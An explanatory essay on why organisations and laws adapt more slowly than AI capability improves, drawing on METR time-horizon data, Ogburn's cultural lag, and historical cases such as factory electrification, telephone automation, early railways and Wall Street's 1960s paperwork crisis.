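# Why organisations adapt more slowly than AI improves, and how governance can keep pace

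## What it means to say that organisations lag behind AI

Adaptation lag is the time between a change in what a technology can do and a working change in the organisation or rule that has to deal with it. Many companies settle their budgets, staffing and software purchases once a year, while AI companies replace their leading models every few months. Cotra (2026) notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 two and a half months after Claude Opus 4.5. A department that plans its year around one model in January will probably see several successors before it plans again.

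The delay can take different forms, even within one firm. IMD's *When AI evolves quarterly, but your organization plans annually* (2026), by Michael Yaziji, a professor at the Swiss business school, describes an unnamed Fortune 500 company whose marketing department used ChatGPT for six months despite a company-wide ban. Marketing had asked IT for approval in January, and IT had promised an answer in the third quarter. Meanwhile, the procurement team spent three months getting approval for an AI tool that analyses contracts. By the time the tool was in use, its vendor had released two newer versions.

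Procurement had a use lag, meaning that a useful tool existed but its benefit came late because the organisation could not adopt it in time. Marketing benefited early, but the company had an oversight lag, a delay in its own checks on the AI it uses. Its only control was a ban, and the legal team took half a year to notice that nobody in marketing obeyed it. This is a single anecdote without names or figures, so it illustrates the distinction but doesn't show how common either delay is.

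Legal lag is the same kind of delay in laws and the bodies that enforce them, and a company can face it even if it isn't lagging itself. For example, an employer might have rebuilt its hiring around AI screening and audit the results every month. The European Union's AI Act treats such screening as high-risk, but the main duties for high-risk systems of this kind apply only from 2 December 2027, according to the amended timetable in *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (Liu, 2026). Legal scholars use the term "pacing problem" for the claim that technology in general changes faster than the law.

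### Ogburn's cultural lag

The underlying idea dates to 1922, when the American sociologist William F. Ogburn proposed his hypothesis of cultural lag. Ogburn distinguished material culture (factories, machines, houses and other physical things) from adaptive culture, the customs, laws and institutions through which people adjust to those things. The two depend on each other but change at different speeds, and in modern times material culture usually changes first. Until adaptive culture catches up, society goes through what Ogburn called a period of maladjustment.

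His main test was industrial accidents in the United States. When tools were simple, few people got hurt at work, and the common law of negligence worked well enough. A court looked for the person at fault and made that person pay. Factories and railways then caused many more injuries. Meanwhile, in cases that began in England in 1837 and in the United States in 1841, the courts gave employers strong defences. An employer could avoid paying by showing that the worker had accepted the ordinary risks of the job, or that the worker or a fellow worker had been careless.

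Workers' compensation laws paid injured workers almost automatically, without requiring proof of fault, and set the amount according to the injury. No state had a general law of this kind in force before 1910. Five had one by the beginning of 1912, 22 by 1915 and 40 by 1920, and Ogburn put the end of the lag at about 1915. The start was harder to date because nobody had counted the early accidents, so he estimated them from later rates. About 3.5 million men worked in industry, transport and trade in 1870. At the accident rates of the 1910s, including roughly one death per thousand workers a year, some 3,500 of them would have died from work accidents in 1870 and about 100,000 would have been disabled for four weeks or longer. Ogburn thought that even at half those rates, a compensation law would hardly have been too early in 1870. He dated the need for such laws to 1850–70 and estimated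 the lag at about half a century.

Germany had a compensation scheme in 1884, so ignorance of the remedy does not explain the delay. Ogburn's list of the causes of lag in general included state legislatures that mostly met every two years, and needs that were often felt by one class when the whole society had to make the change.

The concept's weak point is the starting date, because saying when a law was due requires a judgement about what it should have done. The sociologist C. Wright Mills complained in 1959 that talk of cultural lag disguised such judgements as statements about a sequence in time. *Theoretical inertia in American sociology*, a study of why the concept stayed plausible for so long, similarly argues that it let social scientists appear impartial while they took sides. Ogburn had conceded some of this, writing that adjustment is a matter of degree and that a proposal for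 reform does not in itself prove a lag. The accident case holds up better than most of his examples because deaths and unpaid claims can be counted. A claim that an organisation lags behind AI needs the same precision about which procedure is late and what would count as catching up.

Liu offers a version of that precision for governments. The subject is embodied AI, meaning robots and other machines that sense and act in the physical world, and Liu splits governance lag into parts that one can time separately:

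- Observational lag is the time until the authorities can reliably see where the machines are at work and what they do to people's tasks.
- Institutional lag runs from a verified signal to a substantive response.
- Distributive lag runs from measurable effects on wages, hours or regional employment to the arrival of support for the people affected.

Liu treats a lag as ended by a change in an enforceable duty, a formal regulatory review, a funded adjustment scheme or the delivery of material help, but not by public statements or preliminary consultations. Speed alone is not enough either, because a regulator can respond promptly to everything in its reports while those reports cover only a small share of the machines in use.

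Ogburn's accidents show all of these delays. The missing statistics were an observational lag, and the decades of patching the negligence rules were an institutional one. Even workers who won compensation under the old liability laws had to wait for it. A commission in Illinois found that only 53 per cent were paid within two years. The division also applies inside a company. At Yaziji's firm, the six months before the legal team noticed the use of ChatGPT were observational lag, and any time the firm then needed to write a workable policy was institutional lag. Liu's paper offers a method for measuring these delays more than actual measurements of them. Liu concedes that data on robots with general AI models remain thin, and that these robots may spread more slowly than the models improve.

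### The argument in four premises

The case for worrying about adaptation lag in AI comes down to this:

1. AI capability changes fast, over months.
2. Organisations change slowly, for reasons that last.
3. The resulting gap does harm or wastes benefits.
4. People can narrow the gap by adapting faster, by writing rules that revise themselves, or by slowing AI.

Each premise could be false even if the others are true. If organisations were slow only because AI is unfamiliar, the lag would shrink as managers gained experience. The usual reason for doubting this is that factories took decades to reorganise around electric motors. A gap can also be harmless. Yaziji's procurement team would have lost little by skipping a version that was about to become obsolete, and an organisation that rebuilt its work for every new model would have little time for anything else. The fourth premise combines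 remedies with very different drawbacks, so someone who accepts the first three premises may still reject one or two of the remedies.

### How far a procedure can fall behind

Suppose some measure of AI capability doubles every D months, and an organisation revises a procedure every T months to fit current AI. By t months after a revision, the measure has grown by a factor of 2^(t/D). The procedure is furthest out of date just before the next revision, when the factor reaches 2^(T/D).

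| Time between revisions | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 10.8 | 64 |
| 12 months | 3.3 | 8 |
| 6 months | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| 3 months | 1.3 | 1.7 |

An organisation has to revise its procedures at least once per doubling to stay within a factor of two. The time needed to draft and approve each revision widens the gap. If approval takes three months, as it did for the contract tool, a procedure on a six-month cycle is up to nine months old when its replacement arrives. With D at four months, the factor is then 4.8 instead of 2.8.

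The factor depends only on T/D, the ratio of cycle length to doubling time. With a two-year cycle and a four-month doubling time, an organisation that halves its cycle cuts the factor from 64 to 8. If AI progress slowed so that doubling took eight months, the factor would also fall to 8, and it would fall for every other organisation at the same time. This is why faster adaptation and slower AI appear as alternatives in the fourth premise.

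METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reports a measured value for D, which it calls the "50% time horizon". METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the task length, in human working time, at which an AI agent has a 50% chance of success. METR pays skilled professionals to carry out software tasks and records how long their successful attempts take. It then runs an AI agent on the same tasks and fits a curve for the agent's chance of success at each task length.

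METR first estimated that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Early in 2026, after METR had added longer tasks, *METR Time Horizons* put the growth at roughly tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) extended the tests again, with far longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, gives a doubling time of four months for the plot before this update and says that some capabilities are still improving exponentially. Four months is a fair working figure for late 2026.

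This pace has surprised people who study it professionally. In January 2026 Cotra, who later joined METR, forecast a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, when the best model measured so far had one of about five hours. By early March METR had estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, and Cotra already considered the forecast much too conservative.

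With an interval that wide, METR can only loosely estimate the time horizon of a single model, but the trend across models is more certain. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. A systematic error in the human times could still shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, and the analysis didn't test whether METR may have given its harder tasks to more skilled people. Even a 10 per cent change in the doubling time has a large effect once it compounds. Horizons that double every four months grow 64-fold over a two-year cycle, but that growth could be anywhere from 44-fold to 102-fold if the doubling time is up to 10 per cent longer or shorter.

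The formula also holds D constant, and D may be falling. METR studied Anthropic from the inside for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to research probably caused most of the speed-up. Outsiders cannot check this well, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

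### Why a doubling on a test need not double the demands

The factor of 64 applies to a test score. It would also apply to the strain on a procedure only if that strain grew in proportion to the score, and there are several reasons to doubt that it does.

Most of METR's tasks are self-contained pieces of software work that a computer can mark. METR warns that an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can automate all jobs, because the human times used to measure it are closer to those of a new hire than of an experienced employee, and agents do worse on messier work. Performance was also uneven in the November update, in which METR asked models to design new evaluations and its staff judged none of the results useful.

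The gap is wider in data from real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's trend with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their internal use of AI. For the start of September, the extrapolation gave a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80 per cent reliability. The central estimates were about 12 minutes from OpenAI's data and 9 minutes from Google's, which makes the extrapolated horizon 133 and 177 times as long. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. The comparison relies on converting scores from a different capability index into time horizons, and critics have questioned that index, so the direction of the difference is more reliable than the exact multiples. For an organisation whose work is messy, the relevant D may be much longer than four months.

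AI capability is also hard to measure in equal units. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Extending the length of tasks AI can do from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing measure of AI capability has equal units, as the Celsius scale does, so "twice as capable" has no settled meaning.

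Each procedure is affected only by certain AI abilities. A rule about who may sign a contract is unaffected when an AI agent moves from four-hour to eight-hour programming tasks. But a rule that a named engineer must read every change to the code fails in the first week that the AI produces more than the engineer can read, even if the AI's test scores have stayed the same.

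## Why electric power took decades to change the factory

American manufacturers probably first drove machinery with electric motors in 1883, but their productivity did not jump until the 1920s. Economists often cite this delay as evidence that organisations need decades to adapt to a general-purpose technology, one that most of the economy uses and that prompts further inventions. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) reconstructs the change from the engineering journals and society meetings of the time. Steam engines supplied about 80 per cent of the power capacity that drove machinery in American factories around 1900, and electric motors supplied about 78 per cent by 1929.

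### From one steam engine to a motor in every machine

In a typical steam-powered factory, a single engine turned all the machinery. It drove "line shafts" that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts carried power from these shafts, through shorter countershafts, to the machines. The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, whatever the order of the work. The whole network turned all day even if only a few machines were running, and one broken shaft could stop a room or the entire factory. Belts passed between floors through holes that also let fire spread.

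At first, owners who switched to electricity replaced only the engine. The Ponemah textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, took power from a hydroelectric plant upriver and put its motors in the basement, next to the old engines. One motor drove 1,200 looms and another drove 500. The mill now had cheap power, but its shafts, belts and rows of looms stayed as they were.

During the 1890s, some factories began to divide their machines into groups, each with its own motor and a short line shaft, an arrangement called "group drive". General Electric's works in Schenectady, New York, had 43 motors spread over perhaps 40 shops and departments. Group drive let managers shut down one department while the others kept working, and place related machines together. It also gave architects more freedom. In 1897 the Keating Wheel Company built a factory with six wings at right angles to the main building,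 which a central engine could hardly have served with belts. Within each group, though, the shaft still limited where machines could stand. Group drive typically cut coal use by 20 to 25 per cent, but fuel made up only about 0.5 to 3 per cent of production costs, so the direct saving was less than 1 per cent of those costs.

The last stage was "unit drive", in which each machine had its own motor. This removed the shafts, so managers could arrange machines in the order of the work and move one without disturbing the rest. Overhead cranes could now carry heavy pieces anywhere in the building. Workers had better light and cleaner air, and their machines ran at steadier speeds. A growing firm could add a department without having to rehang shafts.

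In 1901 F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, summarised reports from manufacturers who had switched to electric drive. Output had often risen by 20 or 30 per cent with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed electric drive even if it had needed several times as much power as shafts and belts. These were satisfied customers speaking to engineers, so their gains were probably larger than an average factory could expect. Devine notes that installing motors did not automatically bring these gains.

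### The motors came before the productivity

The table shows the spread of motors alongside two productivity indexes for American manufacturing, all from Devine's article. Both indexes start at 100 in 1879.

| Year | Electric motors' share of mechanical drive capacity | Output per man-hour | Output per unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1879 | none | 100 | 100 |
| 1889 | under 1% | 126.8 | 77.5 |
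| 1899 | under 5% | 146.2 | 69.9 |
| 1909 | just under 25% | 166.5 | 59.4 |
| 1919 | 53% | 186.6 | 48.9 |
| 1929 | 78% | 321.5 | 74.5 |

Output per man-hour grew by 1.3 per cent a year from 1889 to 1919 and by 3.1 per cent a year from 1919 to 1953. Within that second period, growth ran at 5.6 per cent a year in the 1920s and at only about 2.1 per cent over the next 24 years.

Output per unit of capital fell by half between 1879 and 1919, then recovered part of the loss in a single decade. Factories that bought motors but kept their shafts cannot account for most of this fall, because the index had already dropped to 69.9 by 1899, when motors still supplied less than 5 per cent of capacity.

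The last two decades in the table are the best evidence that installing motors was not enough. The motors' share rose by about 28 percentage points between 1909 and 1919 and about 25 points between 1919 and 1929, but output per man-hour rose by 12 per cent in the first decade and 72 per cent in the second.

Devine's explanation is that unit drive became the usual method only after the First World War. Nobody collected comprehensive figures on group and unit drive, so the dating rests on indirect evidence, such as engineers' debates and the design of machine tools. Data on power capacity fit this dating. Unit drive often needed five to seven times as much motor capacity as group drive, because each motor had to handle its own machine's heaviest load. Power capacity per unit of capital, which had barely changed for thirty years, rose by more than a third in the 1920s.

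### Paul David's parallel with computers

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Paul David, an economic historian at Stanford, replied in a 1990 paper, "The Dynamo and the Computer" (a dynamo is an electrical generator), that an observer in 1900 could have made the same complaint about electricity. Factories had to change their buildings, equipment, skills and routines before they got the full benefit of electric power, and David expected the same of computers. Economists now use the term "productivity J-curve" for a related pattern, in which measured productivity stalls while firms reorganise and then rises.

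Slow adoption can explain part of the delay in productivity gains, even if every adopter benefits at once. Suppose a new method cuts the cost of a product by a fraction c, and a share s of output already uses it. The average cost is then (1 − cs) times the old cost, and productivity grows fastest when s is rising fastest relative to that average cost. New methods often spread along an S-shaped curve that is steepest at the halfway point. If this one does, and it cuts costs by 20 per cent, productivity growth peaks when about 53 per cent of output uses it, so large gains should come late.

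David (2000), in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, added figures to the comparison between electric motors and computers. Between 1899 and 1914, the share of factory power capacity in motors that drove tools and machinery directly grew by 26.2 per cent a year. Computers' share of the services from business equipment grew by an estimated 26.4 per cent a year between 1979 and 1997.

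The economist Jack Triplett objected that computer prices had fallen much faster than electricity prices ever did, so the time scale of electrification was a poor guide to computers. David estimated in reply that the real price of computer services had fallen by 7.9 per cent a year between 1987 and 1993. At what David considered the equivalent stage, from 1892 to 1902, electricity prices fell by only 1.3 per cent a year, which rather supports Triplett. They fell much faster later. David's main answer, however, was that the time scale depended on how hard it was to change everything around the new technology.

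David also warned against using the parallel as a forecast. Similar growth rates can be a coincidence, and what firms and governments do next can change the path. The history of the dynamo made it reasonable in 1990 to say it was too early to give up on computers, but it could not show whether or when productivity would surge.

### Why owners kept their shafts

David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, attribute most of the delay before the 1920s to old factories that still worked and were not worth replacing. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose an old factory spends $80 on wages, materials and fuel for each item it makes, and its owner paid for the building long ago. A new factory with unit drive would spend $70, plus $15 to cover the cost of the building and machines. The owner keeps costs lower by staying with the old factory at $80 than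 by building a new one at $85. A competitor starting from nothing keeps costs lower by choosing unit drive at $85 over a new factory with shafts at $95.

Electric utilities sold unit drive more easily to firms building new plants than to firms that already generated their own power. Some old plants kept their line shafts for a very long time, and a shoe factory in Maine still turned its shafts with electric motors in 1962.

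Electricity was expensive for much of this period. Its real price fell by 6.8 per cent a year in the decade after 1902 and by 10 per cent a year from 1912 to 1920, according to David. These rates imply that power in 1920 cost about a fifth of what it had in 1902. Steam turbines and larger networks made it cheaper to generate. Prices also fell because utilities largely escaped regulation by town governments and could raise money for regional systems. The share of factories' motor capacity that ran on purchased power rose from 36 per cent in 1909 to 57 per cent in 1919.

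Utilities increasingly supplied alternating current after 1895. Motors that used it were cheaper and simpler than direct-current motors, but their speed was hard to vary. This ruled them out for many machines until factories began to use more specialised tools that needed only a narrow range of speeds.

Even an owner with cheap power and an empty site needed people who knew how to design an electric factory. David's 1990 paper stressed that experienced architects and engineers were in short supply. *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* quotes David as saying that the principle was clear enough, but someone had to work out the details for many kinds of plant in many places. In 1905 the Detroit Edison Company offered to lend manufacturers motors and to do the engineering and installation for free, which suggests how scarce this knowledge was.

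The machines also had to change. In 1901, toolmakers did not generally build machine tools to connect directly to a motor. By 1904, several of the largest lathe makers had adapted 30 per cent of their range, but the engineer F. B. Duncan was still calling for a complete redesign. A 1928 textbook described motors built into machine tools as only a trend.

Finally, the largest gains depended on changing the factory's layout and the way people worked. With unit drive, a firm could build a light, single-storey factory and move materials through it in a line instead of back and forth. To benefit, it also had to change jobs and routines, and the labour market of the 1920s gave it new reasons to do so. More than a million Europeans a year had emigrated to the United States in the decade before 1914. The war interrupted this flow, and new laws ended it. After 1920, industrial workers' real hourly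 wages were 50 to 70 per cent higher than ten years earlier. Employers raised their hiring standards, and workers changed jobs less often. Steady workers were more valuable in a fast, connected plant, where one disruption could hold up everything else.

David and Wright argue that two largely separate developments, electrification and expensive labour, coincided in the 1920s, at a time of heavy investment in new plant. Total factor productivity in manufacturing (output relative to labour and capital combined) grew by more than 5 per cent a year that decade, up from less than 1 per cent a year over the previous three decades. Productivity growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main industry groups, which suggests a common cause rather than a few lucky inventions. Industries that electrified more also tended to get more output from their capital, but this correlation doesn't separate the effect of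 electric motors from that of the new buildings and machines that often came with them.

Better management probably contributed as well, so some of the decade's gains would have come without unit drive. Devine, in *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing*, points to the growth of large firms run by salaried managers. Around the early 1920s, Ford took control of mines, ships and railways as well as factories, and within five years it had cut the time it took to turn ore in the mine into a finished car from 14 days to 3.4.

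### Did managers simply fail to see the point?

In the popular version of this history, factory owners replaced a steam engine with an electric motor, saw little improvement, and took decades to realise that they should redesign the factory. History News Network's *It took decades for the economic impact of electricity to become clear* gives roughly this account. AcaWiki's summary of David's paper *The dynamo and the computer* blames the delay on managers' "functional fixity", the habit of seeing a thing only in its familiar use.

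Until the 1890s, most manufacturers saw electricity as little more than a good way to bring power to the factory. Sales engineers promised savings on coal, and customers then discovered other benefits. Oberlin Smith, a member of the American Institute of Electrical Engineers, complained that people had spent years discussing whether motors would use more power, when this hardly mattered compared with the other advantages.

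But engineers understood those advantages long before most factories benefited from them. In 1891 H. C. Spaulding was already recommending separate motors for groups of machines. Two years later, a textile mill in Columbia, South Carolina, accepted General Electric's proposal for 17 ceiling-mounted motors, although it was the most expensive bid. Technical societies argued vigorously about group and unit drive between 1895 and 1904. By the end of that period, most observers expected unit drive to win for nearly all large tools, but it took about another twenty years to become the usual method.

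The people at these meetings probably knew much more than the average factory owner, so ignorance may have lasted longer elsewhere. But those who kept recommending group drive had a real argument, which was that machines in a group rarely all needed full power at once, so one shared motor could be much smaller than the separate motors combined. In 1926 F. H. Penney, who worked on motor applications at General Electric, still thought it difficult to choose between the two methods without knowing all the operating conditions.

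### What happened in Britain and Japan

Britain had many small, local electricity companies and was late to build large power stations. Parliament created the Central Electricity Board in 1926, and most of the national grid went up between 1929 and 1933. British factories then electrified quickly, and by the end of the 1930s they had roughly caught up with American ones. Productivity in British manufacturing also grew faster after 1929 than in the five years before. This timing supports the view that a lack of cheap power had delayed electrification in factories.

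The British gains were smaller. Total factor productivity in manufacturing grew by 1.9 per cent a year between 1924 and 1937, up from 0.6 per cent before 1914. Real British labour costs had risen about as fast as those in the United States, so high wages alone cannot explain the larger American gains. David and Wright suggest that American firms had more experience of adapting to high wages and could hire high-school graduates who learned new routines easily.

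Japanese cotton spinners used group drive until the mid-1920s, then began changing to unit drive at about the same time as American factories. By 1930, Japanese manufacturing as a whole had gone further in replacing steam with electricity than American manufacturing had. Many small weaving sheds and match factories had never had steam power, and they bought small electric motors as their first machine power. They had no engine or shafts to scrap, which fits the explanation that old plant slowed the change. But Japan also borrowed a technology that others had already worked out, so its speed fits equally well with the explanation that a lack of know-how slowed the change.

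In one set of estimates, Japanese manufacturing productivity grew by 4.3 per cent a year in the 1920s, about twice the rate of the years before and after. An older set shows slower growth in the 1920s than in the surrounding years. David and Wright prefer the newer estimates because they adjust for working hours and for how heavily factories used their equipment.

### How much of the delay was organisational

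The length of the lag depends on when the technology counts as ready, a difficulty Ogburn also had with industrial accidents. Frank Sprague introduced the first reliable motors of more than one horsepower in 1885, about forty years before unit drive became common. The lag is a little over twenty years if measured from around 1902, when the main components of a universal electricity supply were finally in place. It is roughly a decade, part of it during a world war, if measured from the arrival of cheap utility power between about 1914 and 1917. The later dates are more appropriate for small firms that had to buy their power. Large firms could generate their own, and some were using unit drive by 1901.

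Old plant was not the only obstacle to unit drive, because buyers of new equipment also held back for much of those twenty years. They had already decided to spend the money, so without another obstacle nearly all of them would have chosen unit drive soon after engineers came to favour it. Yet in 1926 Penney could say only that individual drives seemed to predominate among newly installed equipment.

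Poor organisation and missing know-how can therefore account for at most about half of the forty years, and probably much less. Buyers also faced expensive motors, machine tools that didn't suit them and, until the war, costly power. Waiting was usually sensible for owners of working steam plants. Firms that rent AI as an online service have less equipment to write off, but they still have to work out how to reorganise each kind of work.

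## Other cases in which management caught up late

Much of the delay in electrification came from old factories that still worked. Four other cases help show how long organisations take to learn when old buildings are less of an obstacle. In French cotton spinning and American telephone exchanges, the lag mostly led to lost output and money. It contributed to fatal accidents on an early American railway and helped ruin brokerage firms on Wall Street.

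### French cotton mills after 1800

In the 1760s and 1770s, British inventors developed three machines that each spun many threads at once. Until then, spinners had worked at home, making one thread at a time. The machines usually needed water power and closer supervision, so owners had to bring workers together in mills. By 1806 the machines were well known in France and French workshops were building them, but nobody had a standard design for a mill or a proven way to run one.

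A mill owner had to carry power to every floor and arrange the machines so that cotton moved smoothly from one to the next. The building had to let in daylight and withstand constant vibration, and cotton dust caught fire easily. Home spinners had been paid by the piece, but this made little sense in a mill, where the speed of the whole line determined each person's output. British mills took about two generations to find pay and supervision that worked.

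*Technology Adoption and Productivity Growth* (Juhász, Squicciarini and Voigtländer, 2020) uses French government surveys to compare 340 cotton mills in 1806 with 528 around 1840. In 1806, a mill at the 90th percentile produced 8.7 times as much per worker as one at the 10th. By 1840 the ratio had fallen to 3.2. Productivity grew by 3.9 per cent a year at the 10th percentile and by 1.0 per cent at the 90th, so most of the progress came from the disappearance of very unproductive mills.

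Few owners turned a bad mill into a good one. Only 5 per cent of the mills in the 1806 survey were still spinning cotton around 1840, and new mills had replaced the rest. In 1806, the younger half of the mills were 58 per cent more productive than the older half, and newer machines did not explain the difference. By 1840 young mills had no such advantage. The younger mills did better in 1806 because newcomers could copy the layouts that worked, while earlier owners were stuck with the buildings they had. Experience with the machines seems to have mattered less, since the older mills had more of it.

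Floor plans survive for 59 mills. Those built before 1820 had up to seven storeys and ranged from square to ten times as long as they were wide. Later mills typically had about three storeys and were twice as long as they were wide. The sample is small and probably favours large, successful mills, which would make the early experiments look less varied than they were. About 25 years passed between the first survey and the time when good practice had spread.

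### Replacing the telephone operators

Almon Strowger, an undertaker in Kansas City, invented an automatic telephone switch in 1889. He offered it to the Bell System, AT&T's network of companies, but according to the Richmond Fed, Bell did not reply. AT&T installed its first dial telephones in Norfolk, Virginia, in 1919 and replaced its last local operators, on California's Santa Catalina Island, in 1978.

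Until then, operators connected calls by plugging wires into a switchboard. This worked well in small towns but became very complicated in cities, because the number of possible connections grows with roughly the square of the number of subscribers. A network of 45,000 subscribers has more than a billion possible connections. By the 1920s, operators made up over half of AT&T's workforce, and the company worried that it would run out of suitable young women to hire.

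In *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2021) attribute part of the delay to how closely the operators' work was tied to almost everything else AT&T did. Operators timed calls, wrote billing tickets and helped callers who had the wrong number. Dial service needed new handsets, directories and accounting, and sometimes new buildings. Callers in large cities had always asked for an exchange by name, which they couldn't do on a dial with only numbers. AT&T printed letters beside the digits so that they could dial the start of the name. It also had to teach the public to dial, partly through short films in cinemas.

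Feigenbaum and Gross use a simple model to show why a company might reject a machine that does its own job well. Each activity, such as billing, involves its own task and the shared task of switching calls. The cost of the activity is

g = 1 − ½α(s + a) − βm

Here s is 1 if switching is automated and 0 if it is manual, and a is defined the same way for the activity's own task. The saving from automating both tasks is α. The term m is 1 if both tasks use the same method, and β is the benefit of that match.

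With invented values of α = 0.2 and β = 0.15, the cost is 0.85 when both tasks are manual. Automating only the switching raises it to 0.90, because the company loses more from the mismatch between the tasks than it gains from the machine. Automating both tasks lowers the cost to 0.65. Whenever β is greater than ½α, the company would lose money by automating the switching alone, even if the equipment were free. It would have to automate both tasks together, which is profitable only if the total saving covers the cost of all the new equipment.

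Staffing records support the claim that the changes went well beyond the switchboard. In cities of up to 100,000 people, the number of operators fell by nearly half after the change to dial, while the number of clerks and mechanics grew. Total employment in the local telephone industry fell by about 30 per cent.

The management lag was much shorter than the 89 years between Strowger's invention and the last manual exchange. AT&T tested automatic equipment in the early 1900s and found that it neither saved much money nor improved the service. The machines took about another decade to match operators for speed and accuracy. In 1917 AT&T began recommending them for large cities, and by 1940 dial service had reached 60 per cent of the Bell System.

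Most of the remaining exchanges were small and had little to gain from automating. If switching costs grow with the square of the number of subscribers, an exchange with ten times as many subscribers saves about a hundred times as much by automating. By 1940, 98 per cent of the 50 largest cities in the study had at least partly changed to dial, compared with 7 per cent of those outside the largest 500. Britain and Australia, where the state ran the telephones, also took more than 60 years from their first automatic exchange to their last manual one. Poor organisation therefore explains at most part of the first 30 years of delay.

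### A collision on the Western Railroad

On 5 October 1841, two passenger trains of the Western Railroad collided head-on between Worcester, Massachusetts, and Albany, New York. The crash killed a conductor and a passenger and injured 17 others, according to Wikipedia's *List of rail accidents (before 1880)*. The company already had a rulebook, which it had published the year before.

After this and other accidents, the railway's chief engineer, George W. Whistler, split the line into divisions and set up a system of regular reports. The plan appeared before the end of 1841 in a report on avoiding collisions. The business historian Alfred Chandler considered it the first modern, carefully defined internal structure in an American company. He thought railways had to invent this kind of management because no earlier business had controlled so many people and so much property over such distances.

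Kracman (2025), in *Imperial Origins of the Large Corporation*, disagrees with Chandler and traces this form of management to the US Army. From 1817 the Army built up specialist departments, regional divisions and a long chain of command. In 1821 it published a manual of regulations with printed forms for regular reports. Army engineers took these methods to the Baltimore and Ohio Railroad, which in 1828 adopted rules modelled on the Army's and in places copied from them. Whistler, a West Point graduate, had written the Western Railroad's 1840 rulebook with two other Army engineers.

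This is strong evidence that the Baltimore and Ohio and the Western borrowed from the Army. The evidence is weaker for the New York and Erie Railroad, whose superintendent in the 1850s, Daniel McCallum, had no obvious military background. He may have reached similar solutions because he faced similar problems. Either way, a workable structure had existed for about twenty years before the collision. Much of the railways' lag was therefore a delay in applying known methods.

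Other railways then had to make the change for themselves. The Pennsylvania Railroad sent Herman Haupt to study lines in New England, including the Western, and adopted its own structure in 1849. The Erie had nearly 500 miles of track and received prompt reports of delays and accidents by telegraph. According to McKinsey, its difficulty was using all this information. McCallum divided the line into regions, required daily reports and produced one of the first organisation charts.

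### Wall Street's paperwork crisis

In the 1960s, a broker who sold shares had to deliver paper certificates to the buyer's broker, and settling a trade took five business days. Trading on the New York Stock Exchange roughly tripled between 1964 and 1968, according to the SEC Historical Society's *Transformation & Regulation*, while the offices that handled the certificates still did much of their work by hand. Clerks worked seven days a week, but the certificates piled up. In a 1971 study, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) blamed the industry's lack of preparation for "massive levels" of late deliveries.

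Other large American companies had been buying computers throughout the decade, but brokers had less reason to, because their commissions were fixed and so rivals could not undercut them. Automation was also harder than it looked. George Schussel, who supervised work on these systems for the software company Informatics in 1969, recalled in an introduction to Schussel (1969) that he was surprised at how complicated they were.

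The Exchange responded by opening for fewer hours. But according to DTCC's *The Story of The Depository Trust & Clearing Corporation*, the market traded 2.93 billion shares in 1968, about 400 million more than the year before, in 12 per cent fewer hours. That is about 32 per cent more shares per hour, so the shorter hours gave the clerks only limited relief.

The Exchange also barred some firms that had fallen behind from advertising or taking new customers, and made others limit their daily trades. From December 1968, brokers had to set aside capital equal to 10 per cent of the value of shares that were 40 to 49 days late, rising to 30 per cent after 60 days. Time's *Wall Street* reported in 1969 that some firms had to borrow to meet this rule. The rule gave brokers a reason to clear their backlogs, but it also tied up money at firms that were already struggling.

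A more lasting remedy began in 1968, when the Exchange opened a computerised service that recorded changes of ownership without moving the certificates. It covered shares held in brokers' names, which made up 75 per cent of the Exchange's trading, though adding all the listed companies took longer. The New York Stock Exchange (1971) told Congress that, between 1967 and 1970, a crushing load of paperwork was followed by a squeeze between costs and income that brought many firms to financial disaster. The paperwork was therefore only one cause of the failures.

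### Harm, speed and known remedies

| Technology or change | Practice that failed | Length of the gap | Main cost | What closed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spinning machines in France | Improvised mill layouts and old pay systems | About 25 years from 1806 | Low output and closed mills | New mills that copied good ones |
| Automatic telephone switches | Connecting every call by hand | 30 years to AT&T's first dial service, 59 more to its last conversion | Rising costs in large cities | Better switches and changes across the company |
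| Early American railways | Running a long line without clear divisions and reports | About a decade from the first lines, but under three months from the collision | Deaths and injuries | A new structure, partly borrowed from the Army |
| Fast-growing share trading | Moving paper certificates by hand | About 1967 to 1970 | Late deliveries and failed brokers | Limits on trading and a computerised record |

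Managers acted soonest where the lag caused visible harm. A head-on collision is hard to ignore, and the Exchange could count how many days late each delivery was. The owner of a badly designed cotton mill might see only low profits, which could have many other causes.

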